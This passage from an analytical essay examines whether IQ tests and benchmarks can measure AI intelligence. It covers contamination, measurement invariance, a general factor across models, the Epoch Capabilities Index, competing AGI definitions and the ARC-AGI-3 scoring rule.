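If full marks are worth 137.5 and the model has memorised two thirds of the test, this comes to 91.7 + 33.3 + 5a, or 125 + 5a. Contamination raises the intercept and flattens the slope. If the model has memorised a fifth of the test, the line is 107.5 + 12a, and a machine of ability 1 scores 119.5 instead of 115. If it has memorised the whole test, its score no longer depends on its ability.

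The usual safeguard against contamination is to write new questions and keep them private, as Lott did for TrackingAI. OpenAI's o3 scored lower on his questions than on Mensa's. Contamination may explain the gap, but his questions may also have been harder.

Keeping test questions private offers less protection against practice on similar ones. People also practise for IQ tests, but Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015) note in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?* that practice raises people's scores only to a limited extent, and they see no guarantee that the same limit holds for machines. A developer can train a model on far more puzzles than anyone could work through in a lifetime.

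Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, accuse developers of cramming. The best score on the exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, rose from about 8% in early 2025 to 38.3% a year later. They conclude that the models have only become better at the kinds of questions on the exam. But scores would also have risen if the models had become more capable in general, so the rise alone doesn't show which explanation is right. A new exam of the same kind and difficulty, written after the models were finished, would be a better test.

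### Questions that separate people

Test publishers choose questions that separate people from one another. They drop a question that everyone answers correctly, even if it tests an important ability, because it doesn't help rank people. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo give this as a main reason for their view that IQ tests are not for machines. They argue that some important elements of intelligence are common to almost all humans and appear only in tests for small children, people with intellectual disabilities, or animals. Examiners can assume that people have these abilities, but not that machines do.

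Test designers could instead keep only the questions that people pass and machines fail, as websites do with CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that visitors type in to prove they are human. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo object that such a test would measure whether the test-taker is human, not how intelligent it is, and that its designers would have to keep replacing it as machines improved. The exam that Riemer and Peter discuss has a similar bias because its compilers rejected any question that a leading model could already answer, which partly explains the low scores at its launch.

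Questions that are hard for people may also be easy for machines, and the reverse. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that someone could program a machine to fail the easy items and solve the difficult ones. On an invariant test, the order of difficulty should be much the same for people and machines of equal ability. Several recent studies compare the two orders, mostly on school and academic questions rather than IQ puzzles:

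- *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) finds little or no positive correlation on most datasets between how hard questions are for models and human measures of their difficulty. On some measures the correlation is negative.
- *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.52 between the difficulty that people assign to competition mathematics problems and models' accuracy on them. The sign is as expected, but the paper considers the relationship too weak to treat the two as equivalent.
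- *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compares how probable a model finds the correct answer with the share of people who choose it. The correlations are highest on one set of reading questions, at 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. On some history questions for fourth-graders, certain models were more confident of the right answer when the question was harder for children.
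- *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study of a Brazilian school examination with 1,031 questions, in which ten models systematically underestimated how hard the questions were for people.

Human ratings of difficulty are noisy, so the correlations would be imperfect even if the test worked the same way for people and machines. But correlations near zero are hard to explain by noise alone.

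### No average machine

IQ norms are calculated from a human population, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the idea of an average machine ridiculous. Machines have no natural population, since programmers can write almost any behaviour. Without a population, one can't calculate correlations between tests or the loadings on g that are derived from them. The human loadings don't apply to machines either. In people, series completion has a high loading on g and arithmetic a relatively low one, but machines were already good at both by 2012, when they were still bad at reading distorted text, which people do without thinking.

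The large number of models now available doesn't fully solve this problem. A public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face listed about 4,500, but many were variants of a few originals. Norms for people would be unreliable too if most of the sample came from a few families.

Scores outside the human range are especially hard to interpret. Besold and colleagues ask what an IQ of 20 or 524 would mean for a machine. Once a machine reaches the maximum score on an ordinary test, its score stays the same even if it keeps improving.

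Hernández-Orallo had tried to avoid human norms altogether. In the 1990s, he and a colleague built a test of letter sequences and defined each sequence's difficulty mathematically, as roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that could generate it. The test used sequences with difficulties from 7 to 14. People's results correlated strongly with their results on some IQ tests. But Sanghi and Dowe's short program could score slightly better than people on it, even though the definition of difficulty was sound and the program's abilities were very narrow. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that a proper test would have to work for people, animals and machines alike, and expected that building one would take decades.

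### The case for abandoning human tests

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of this argument in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, a position paper that first appeared in 2025. They compare using human tests on AI to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would conclude from a zero that the robot is dead. First, they object that publishers calibrate a test on a particular population, and the loadings they find there need not hold for a model. Second, the trait itself may not carry over, because psychologists derived it from humans, who have bodies and social lives. In the invented example, the machine would then have no ability a for the second line to describe.

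Sühr and colleagues support the argument with a small experiment that uses a personality test, not an IQ test. One item asks people how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. It is supposed to measure open-mindedness, one of the five traits in the Big Five model of personality. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on that trait. When they gave the 60-item test to GPT-4 a hundred times, the loading was 0.25. Open-mindedness therefore explains 36% of the variation in people's answers to the item, but about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's.

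This is weak evidence about machine intelligence, partly because it concerns personality and partly because running one model a hundred times is more like interviewing one person a hundred times than interviewing a hundred people. The runs differ only through the randomness in how the model picks its words, and on 18 of the 60 items they did not differ at all. Low loadings would therefore be expected even if the inventory captured real differences between models. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is disputable. Their argument strictly needs to show only that loadings found in people can't be assumed to hold for models, and the experiment does show that.

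### Checking human tests on models

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 language models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They first tested reliability, which is how consistent answers stay when nothing important changes. When they reworded the statements, most models were about as consistent as a comparison group of 150 Americans. But when they reversed the order of the answer options, which hardly affects people, many models changed their answers. The least consistent, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave the same answer only 19% of the time on the sexism questionnaire.

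The results were mixed on validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Scores on the different questionnaires were related to one another much as they are in people. For example, models that scored higher for racism also tended to score higher for sexism, with a correlation of 0.47. But Jung and colleagues also asked the models for practical help, having them write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to black and white users, and advise on moral dilemmas. The correlations between questionnaire scores and behaviour on these tasks were weak or negative, and for sexism and racism the models with better scores tended to behave worse.

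These figures are imprecise because the study covered so few models. A rough 95% interval for the correlation of 0.47 runs from about zero to 0.78. Still, the study is a useful warning that models whose scores on different tests correlate the way people's do may not behave like people outside those tests.

Personality inventories have similar problems. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models agreed with both a statement and its opposite, refused nearly 30% of items on standard scales, and shifted their scores by 5 to 20% when researchers translated the same item. Comparisons between models can also fail. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), four models used demographic details to answer a 44-item inventory in the role of particular people. Between any two models, 16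 to 22 of the items had significantly different loadings, which measure how strongly an item is related to a trait.

These results apply only partly to IQ tests. A model can describe itself as fair-minded on a questionnaire and still write a biased letter, but an IQ test scores its answers to puzzles, not its description of itself. Sensitivity to format also affects tests with right answers. Sühr and colleagues cite work in which changing the order of the answer options lowered models' accuracy on a test of academic knowledge. The gaps between TrackingAI's picture and word scores are another example of this sensitivity.

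Lin gives a more extreme example from research on false beliefs, which tests whether the test-taker can work out what someone else wrongly believes. GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved 97.5% of one set of stories in which an object was *in* a box, but none when the object was *on* the box. The change matters because an object on a box is in plain view, but a person who understood the first version would notice that.

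### What a score can still tell us

A score can be useful even where invariance fails. Suppose a company gives 40 models the same puzzles and also measures how many invoices each processes correctly. If models with higher puzzle scores reliably process more invoices correctly, the company can use the puzzles to choose its next model, whatever ability the puzzles measure. It would need invariance to conclude that a machine and a person with equal scores have equal ability, but to choose between models it only needs the link between puzzle scores and invoices to hold among machines, including new ones.

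Researchers can check whether a model's result on the bar exam, the test that lawyers must pass, correlates with its performance on other legal tasks. Riemer and Peter therefore go too far when they say that for AI a human exam measures only performance on the exam itself. But the company would have to base its forecast on data about machines, and human norms would not help. The forecast would also fail for a model whose developer had trained it on the puzzles and not on invoices.

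Results on individual test items also count as evidence. If a model solves a matrix puzzle it has never seen, it can find the rule in that puzzle, by whatever means. This refutes the claim that no machine can solve such puzzles, without requiring norms or a theory of intelligence. Besold and colleagues argue that researchers who interpret the scores with caution can also use a model's failures to learn what it still lacks, and can find shortcomings in a test when a plainly unintelligent program succeeds on it.

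Comparing models on one fixed test is also reasonable if they all receive the questions in the same form and none has had special access to them. Sühr and colleagues accept that such rankings are often stable. When researchers rebuilt two well-known sets of test images from scratch, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues add that this stability depends on the models having been trained on the same data, which is rarely true of chatbots from competing companies.

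A ranking also depends on the mix of questions. MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If those were its only subjects, an improvement of ten percentage points in law would raise a model's overall score by 8.5 points, while the same improvement in chemistry would raise it by 1.5.

A score of 130 does not show that a machine can do what a person with the same score can do. That inference relies on correlations found in people, and on untested abilities that nearly all people share. The bar exam illustrates the second point. GPT-4's passing result was widely publicized, but Sühr and colleagues also mention that a judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing court cases that an AI system had made up. The exam doesn't test whether candidates invent precedents when they can't find any, because very few people qualified to sit it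 would do so.

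## Do AI systems have one general ability that rises with each generation?

The correlations that define g in people may not hold for machines, but researchers can calculate new ones by treating each language model as a test-taker. If models that do well on one test also do well on most others, machines have their own general factor, and we can use a model's high score on one test to help predict its scores on the rest.

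### Correlations between tests

The best-known study of this kind is Ilić and Gignac (2023), *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, published in final form in the journal Intelligence in 2024. They downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, removed near-duplicates, leaving 591, and compared their scores on 12 tests of mathematics, common sense, reading and academic knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with a typical 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the differences between models (the average of the 12 squared loadings), compared with 40 to 50% in people.

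An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023), found three factors rather than one in a sample of 29 models: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. But models that were strong on one factor tended to be strong on the others too. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and at 0.51 with reasoning.

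Most of these models were small even for their time, and all are now obsolete. The pattern has held up in newer ones:

- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses 156 models on ten benchmarks. A single factor accounts for 75% of the differences, and every benchmark has a loading above 0.76.
- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks.
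- Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds a median correlation of 0.73 between the models' rankings on 17 benchmarks. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Krakauer thinks the general factor is now weakening. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on. But the later group contains only four models. If four models took four unrelated tests, chance alone would give the largest component a share of about 60%, so the drop may be due to chance. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

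### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one number captures so much, it is tempting to calculate it and follow it over time. Epoch does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope depends on how widely the tasks in the benchmark vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

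In an invented example, two benchmarks both have a slope of 2, but the easy one has a difficulty of 1 and the hard one a difficulty of 3.

| Model | Capability | Score on easy benchmark | Score on hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| B | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| C | 3 | 98% | 50% |

Models B and C are one unit apart, but their scores differ by 10 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 38 on the hard one. The formula also allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. Suppose A took only the easy benchmark and C only the hard one. B's scores of 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one show that the hard one is two units harder, which places A and C on the same scale. Ho and colleagues needed such links because they had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

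The top score on this scale rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 in the latest figures from Globaia, which charts Epoch's data. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in many steps before answering. Models without this training have gained 6 points a year. Older scores can shift slightly when Epoch adds new results, because it refits its whole statistical model each time.

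### Why an ECI point is not an IQ point

Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because both are meant to measure broad capability rather than particular skills. The index's scores also look like IQs, and their rise of 14 points a year is close to Altman's figure of one standard deviation, which is 15 points on an IQ test.

The resemblance is a coincidence of how Epoch set the scale. The formula predicts the same scores if we add 10 to every capability and every difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. The data therefore don't determine the zero or the size of the unit, so Epoch chose both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI point is one twentieth of the gap between those two models, while an IQ point is one fifteenth of a standard deviation in a human population. If Epoch had set GPT-5 at 140, the same progress would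 be 7 points a year.

We also can't just add people to the scale and read off an IQ. In the formula, a test-taker with a higher capability, C, has a higher expected score on every benchmark. But on the Wechsler subtests, GPT-4o scored far above the average person on general knowledge and far below on spotting the missing part of a picture, so no single value of C can fit both results.

The index can be used to test Altman's claim about logarithms. For three families of Meta's Llama models, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the computing power used in training. On average, ten times as much computing power added about 0.39 units on their original scale, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Estimates for the three families ranged from about 0.28 to 0.46. This relationship has the same form as Altman's equation, with measured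 capability in place of intelligence. But whether the line is straight depends on the scale, and this scale depends on the choice of an S-shaped curve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises this problem for any claim about how fast AI is progressing.

### Where the common factor comes from

In a group of children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Publishers of IQ tests avoid this problem by norming each age group separately, but studies of language models usually mix old and new models. Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is the level of its generation plus a part specific to that test, and the standard deviation of the levels is twice that of the specific parts. The tests then correlate at 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, even if they are uncorrelated within each generation. Epoch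 AI warns that correlations are higher for benchmarks whose results cover models released years apart.

Krakauer checked how much of the general factor comes from mixing generations of models. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the differences between models on each of the five benchmarks. After he removed the trend over time, the largest component still explained 77% of the remaining differences, compared with 90% before, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71. So the factor isn't just a result of mixing generations.

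Models released in the same month also differ in how much computing power and data went into them, and more of either tends to improve many abilities at once. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's score on the general factor and its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The gains were largest up to about 10 billion parameters. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) studied about 100 public models and found that a few underlying capabilities could describe their performance. Families of models differed only in how efficiently they turned computing power into those capabilities. The general factor may therefore largely reflect how much effective computing power a developer used.

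Developers may also work on many abilities separately. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers pay for progress on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. A new test of something unusual could help tell them apart, but people outside the companies can't tell what is unusual for a model because they don't know what it was trained on.

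This difference affects forecasts of whether AI could supply everything people demand. In the deep world, a model that gets better at programming and mathematics should also get better at running a hotel, even if nobody trained it for that. In the contingent world, someone has to collect data about running hotels and about each of the thousands of other things people pay for. Developers have a lot of money, so this may still happen, but progress on benchmarks would be weak evidence of how well models would do work that nobody has yet trained them to do.

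The choice of models and tests can also strengthen the factor. Counting variants of one model as independent cases makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Ilić and Gignac got similar results from samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, which eases that concern. But they reduced the sample to 591 by comparing names and parameter counts, so two descendants of the same model could both remain if their names differed enough. Nine of their 12 measures also came from one benchmark, MMLU, and none tested spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. A battery that included the picture puzzles that GPT-4o failed might have produced a weaker factor.

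### What the single number leaves out

Epoch looked for a second dimension in its benchmark data. The largest component captured about half of the differences, and the second largest was borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on this second component if they were good at operating software and completing multi-step tasks but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness". This pattern fits Anthropic's emphasis on programming, and Epoch takes it as slight evidence for the contingent world.

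Krakauer also found smaller groupings of tests. After he subtracted the general factor, competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming problems (0.53). Seven of the ten correlations were negative, which he interprets as a trade-off between specialised skills. But subtracting a common factor from five tests leaves remainders that nearly cancel out, which alone pushes their average correlation to about −0.25. Krakauer's average was −0.24, so the negative correlations are little evidence of a trade-off.

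The single number still predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula of Ho and colleagues explains on average 81% of the differences in scores. Its errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better.

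These differences matter most among the best models, which are similar in overall capability. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported in November 2026 that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came last of three models on a programming benchmark, scoring 61.2%, behind GPT-6 Astra at 65.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 69.9%. Gemini came first on a benchmark of business workflows, with 53.9% to Fable's 51.4% and Astra's 41.4%.

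When models have such different strengths, the choice of tests can decide the ranking. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that the company Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index twice within about a week in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 61 to 66 before the changes and by 55 to 57 after the first. The second change brought them level at 53.

Researchers call a profile of abilities "jagged" when it combines great strengths with serious weaknesses. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models on his blog, reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the management scholar Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". Mowshowitz sees an even sharper contrast in GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he writes that it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble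 working out what the user wants. This is a reviewer's judgment, not a measurement, but a human consultant with the same profile would be hard to find.

### Rating the tasks instead

Another approach is to measure what each task demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides 18 rubrics for rating a task on separate scales. *Scales++* (2025), which builds on that work, lists logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, verbal expression, knowledge of natural science and "mind modelling" (working out what others think) among the scales. A language model, GPT-4o, rates each task from 0 to 5 on every scale. Researchers then track how an AI system's success rate changes as the demand on a scale rises. The level at which it succeeds half the time is a natural measure of its ability on that scale.

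Suppose one system has an ability of 5 in quantitative reasoning and 2 in mind modelling, and another has 3 and 4. Both average 3.5, so a single average score can't distinguish them. Replying to an angry customer might demand a 1 in quantitative reasoning and a 4 in mind modelling. The second system would have about an even chance of succeeding, while the first would probably fail.

The levels describe the tasks and don't depend on any population of people or models, which avoids a problem with IQ for machines. Zhou and colleagues also trained a program to predict from a task's demands whether a given system will succeed. They report that it predicts well on new questions from familiar benchmarks and on tasks and benchmarks it has not seen. That is a harder test than explaining scores already in the data, although a system that succeeds on benchmark questions may still fail at a job. The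 method also depends on the rubrics covering everything that matters. The scales that *Scales++* lists include spatial reasoning and navigation, but not grip, touch or control of movement.

*ADELE technical blog* makes a similar point about factor analysis. Psychologists needed decades to develop tests that cover most of human intelligence, and AI may need different tests. Factor analysis also misses any ability that every model in the sample lacks, just as correlations among workers miss the abilities they all share.

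The evidence supports the IQ analogy for ranking models. Across a wide range of text and software tasks, a model that beats another on some tests will probably beat it on others, and newer models are generally better. The evidence doesn't show that the models' common factor is the same thing as g in people, or that a given score corresponds to a human level of ability. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or "achievement", meaning knowledge and skill acquired in training. The distinction may not matter to a customer who just wants a correct tax return, but it does matter when the customer wants something that no developer has trained a model to do.

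## Have AI systems already reached the general human level?

The general factor ranks language models, but it doesn't show when one becomes as capable as a person. People who think AI has passed that point usually call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the breadth of ability of a capable person. Several prominent people made this claim in 2026. Whether they are right depends on what the newest models can do and on how AGI is defined, because some definitions require far more than others.

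### Five definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the work it can do. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence across every environment a computer could simulate. They treat it as a matter of degree and don't specify a human level. Google DeepMind's 2023 framework, *Levels of AGI*, rates breadth and performance separately. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of tasks. An "emerging" AGI only has to match or slightly beat an unskilled person, and the framework already placed ChatGPT at that level.

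François Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation to run his puzzle tests for AI. The foundation's definition of AGI, given in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), puts the most weight on how efficiently a system learns. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares machines with a well-educated adult.

| Definition | What counts as AGI | Does it require physical work? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | Unclear; it depends on how much valuable work is physical |
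| Legg and Hutter | No threshold; intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments | No |
| *Levels of AGI* | A chosen level of performance on a wide range of tasks | No |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | The ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can | Yes if "any skill" is literal, but their tests include none |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | No; they leave out motor skills and touch |

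Earlier predictions of human-level machines assumed they could do physical work. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* A system could satisfy several of the definitions in the table without being able to grease a car. So even if AGI has arrived by one of these definitions, machines may not be able to do every task people pay for.

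Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "replacement AI", for something closer to that. Replacement AI performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people do, so it has to meet most of the capability reading and the supply reading's price condition. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their AGI score does not directly predict automation.

### Scoring ten abilities

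Hendrycks and colleagues turn their definition of AGI into a percentage. They give 10 points to each of ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, so 100% means AGI. Each ability's points are divided among narrower abilities, and graders decide whether a system can do the tasks. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for finding rules, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to feedback.

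| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
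| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 improved most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. It still scored zero for storing new memories and zero for avoiding invented facts, which is worth 4 of the 10 points for retrieval.

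In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only these two models. The 57% is probably too low for the newest systems. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which includes a card game where players infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, infers the unstated rules of whole games, though full marks for adaptation would add only one point.

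Adding up the points can also hide a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest parts, yet an engine with nine perfect parts and one missing part would score 90% on their scale. They acknowledge the problem and recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total. A geometric mean, which multiplies the fractions scored in the ten areas and takes the tenth root, would fit the engine comparison better. GPT-5 scores 0% on that measure because it scores zero for memory storage. If it earned a single point for storage, the geometric mean would rise to 49%, while the ordinary total would rise only from 57% to 58%. Neither method measures how much the missing memory matters in a particular job.

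Treating 100% as the human level has another problem. A person deaf from birth would lose most of the points for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues say that someone with full marks would be "highly proficient" and have mastered everything tested, which many well-educated adults have not. A score below 100% is therefore weaker evidence against AGI than it looks.

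*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades rival definitions of AGI, rates this approach highly for breadth. Psychologists fixed the list of abilities in advance, so a developer can't pass by choosing the tests its model is good at. But the paper notes that breadth across known abilities is different from success in unfamiliar conditions. It also finds the definition unclear on whether a system that performs only when prompted qualifies.

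### The claim that AGI is already here

In early 2026, Chen and colleagues argued in an essay in *Nature* that AI had already reached AGI. Their critics Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus write in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that much of the argument rests on test performance, including success on the Turing test. In that test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses in writing with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Such evidence is appealing because we can't inspect a stranger's thoughts either, so we judge their intelligence by what they say and do. Anyone who accepts that evidence for people needs a reason to reject it for machines.

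Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived even earlier. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that it was already here, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* explains that Agüera y Arcas separates generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but people could ask them to do almost anything. Agüera y Arcas believes that predicting the next word forces a model to learn so much about the world that mastering language opens the way to everything else. In people, language is more separate from other abilities, since some patients who lose their speech to brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess.

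*AGI is Here*, a forum post by a programmer, is more modest and calls current systems "minimum viable AGI". It concedes that they have no robot bodies and that nobody has completely solved continual learning. Its main evidence is how much coding work its author can now hand over to AI, which is more than the author would expect of a junior engineer.

The best-known claims followed the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published by the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Earlier in the year, Huang had already said that AGI had arrived and, according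 to TechSpot, cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

Both men also have a commercial interest in the answer, though this doesn't make them wrong. The missing definition is a bigger problem, because without one nobody can say what evidence would refute their claims. OpenAI's charter could have supplied one, but Information Age quotes Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, who says the company's own definitions "expose serious flaws" in the claims about Astra. In late October, EconoTimes (2026) reported that OpenAI had given no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable tasks.

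### The case against

Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who also published a short reply in Nature, accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the meaning of AGI. The term originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and passing a fixed set of tests was never enough. They point out that the chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a Turing test by using conversational tricks and exploiting gullible judges. In medical studies, models still answered correctly when key information was missing, which suggests they had found shortcuts. The models also became unreliable after small changes to the questions.

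They also argue that two systems can behave alike for different reasons. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even ones they had never seen. Few people would say the pigeons were reasoning abstractly. In a newer study, language models and people rated how reliable news sources were. The models often gave the same ratings as people, but when evidence was limited or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models stayed confident.

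For a buyer, a difference in the underlying process matters only if it eventually produces different results. The confident ratings are an example, because a newspaper that used the model as a fact-checker would be satisfied until a doubtful source came up. The pigeons are less persuasive, since a pigeon that always found the right photographs would do that job well. Quattrociocchi and colleagues need evidence that models fail when conditions change, and their medical example supports this better than the pigeons do.

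Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite 2023 studies of which tasks AI could automate, and the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. The studies predate the systems in dispute, and the estimate is a forecast. Economic effects are also an imperfect measure of general intelligence, because firms may be slow to adopt a generally intelligent machine or quick to adopt a narrow one that saves money.

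Other critics focus on learning. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. It would be more compact than a person and, despite having read far less, would learn and reason better. His objection is to how models acquire their abilities, and a customer might not care how much a model had read. The lack of long-term memory affects customers more directly. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as a form of amnesia that forces models to relearn the context in every interaction. Developers compensate by giving the model a long record to read, which gets expensive and fails for work that accumulates over weeks.

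Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta, has long argued that language models lack lasting memory, an understanding of the physical world and a real ability to plan. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar objection about memory. The results on ARC-AGI-3 make LeCun's objection about planning harder to defend.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is the best available test of whether AI can handle novelty, because it puts a system in a game it has never seen and doesn't explain the rules or the goal. Chollet's original test, from 2019, used static puzzles in which the test-taker infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The foundation later suspected that models had trained on many similar puzzles. In one trial, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although nobody had mentioned the numbering or the name of the test.

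The new version has 135 games, 110 of them private. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and the player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The player has to experiment to learn what the objects do and what counts as winning, then apply this in harder levels that combine several rules. The games don't advance until the player moves, so quick reflexes don't help.

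Ten members of the public tried each game. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to this standard, and does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. Over the whole project, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

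The score depends on how many moves a system needs. If a typical successful person completes a level in h moves and the machine takes a moves, the level score is

S = (h / a)²,

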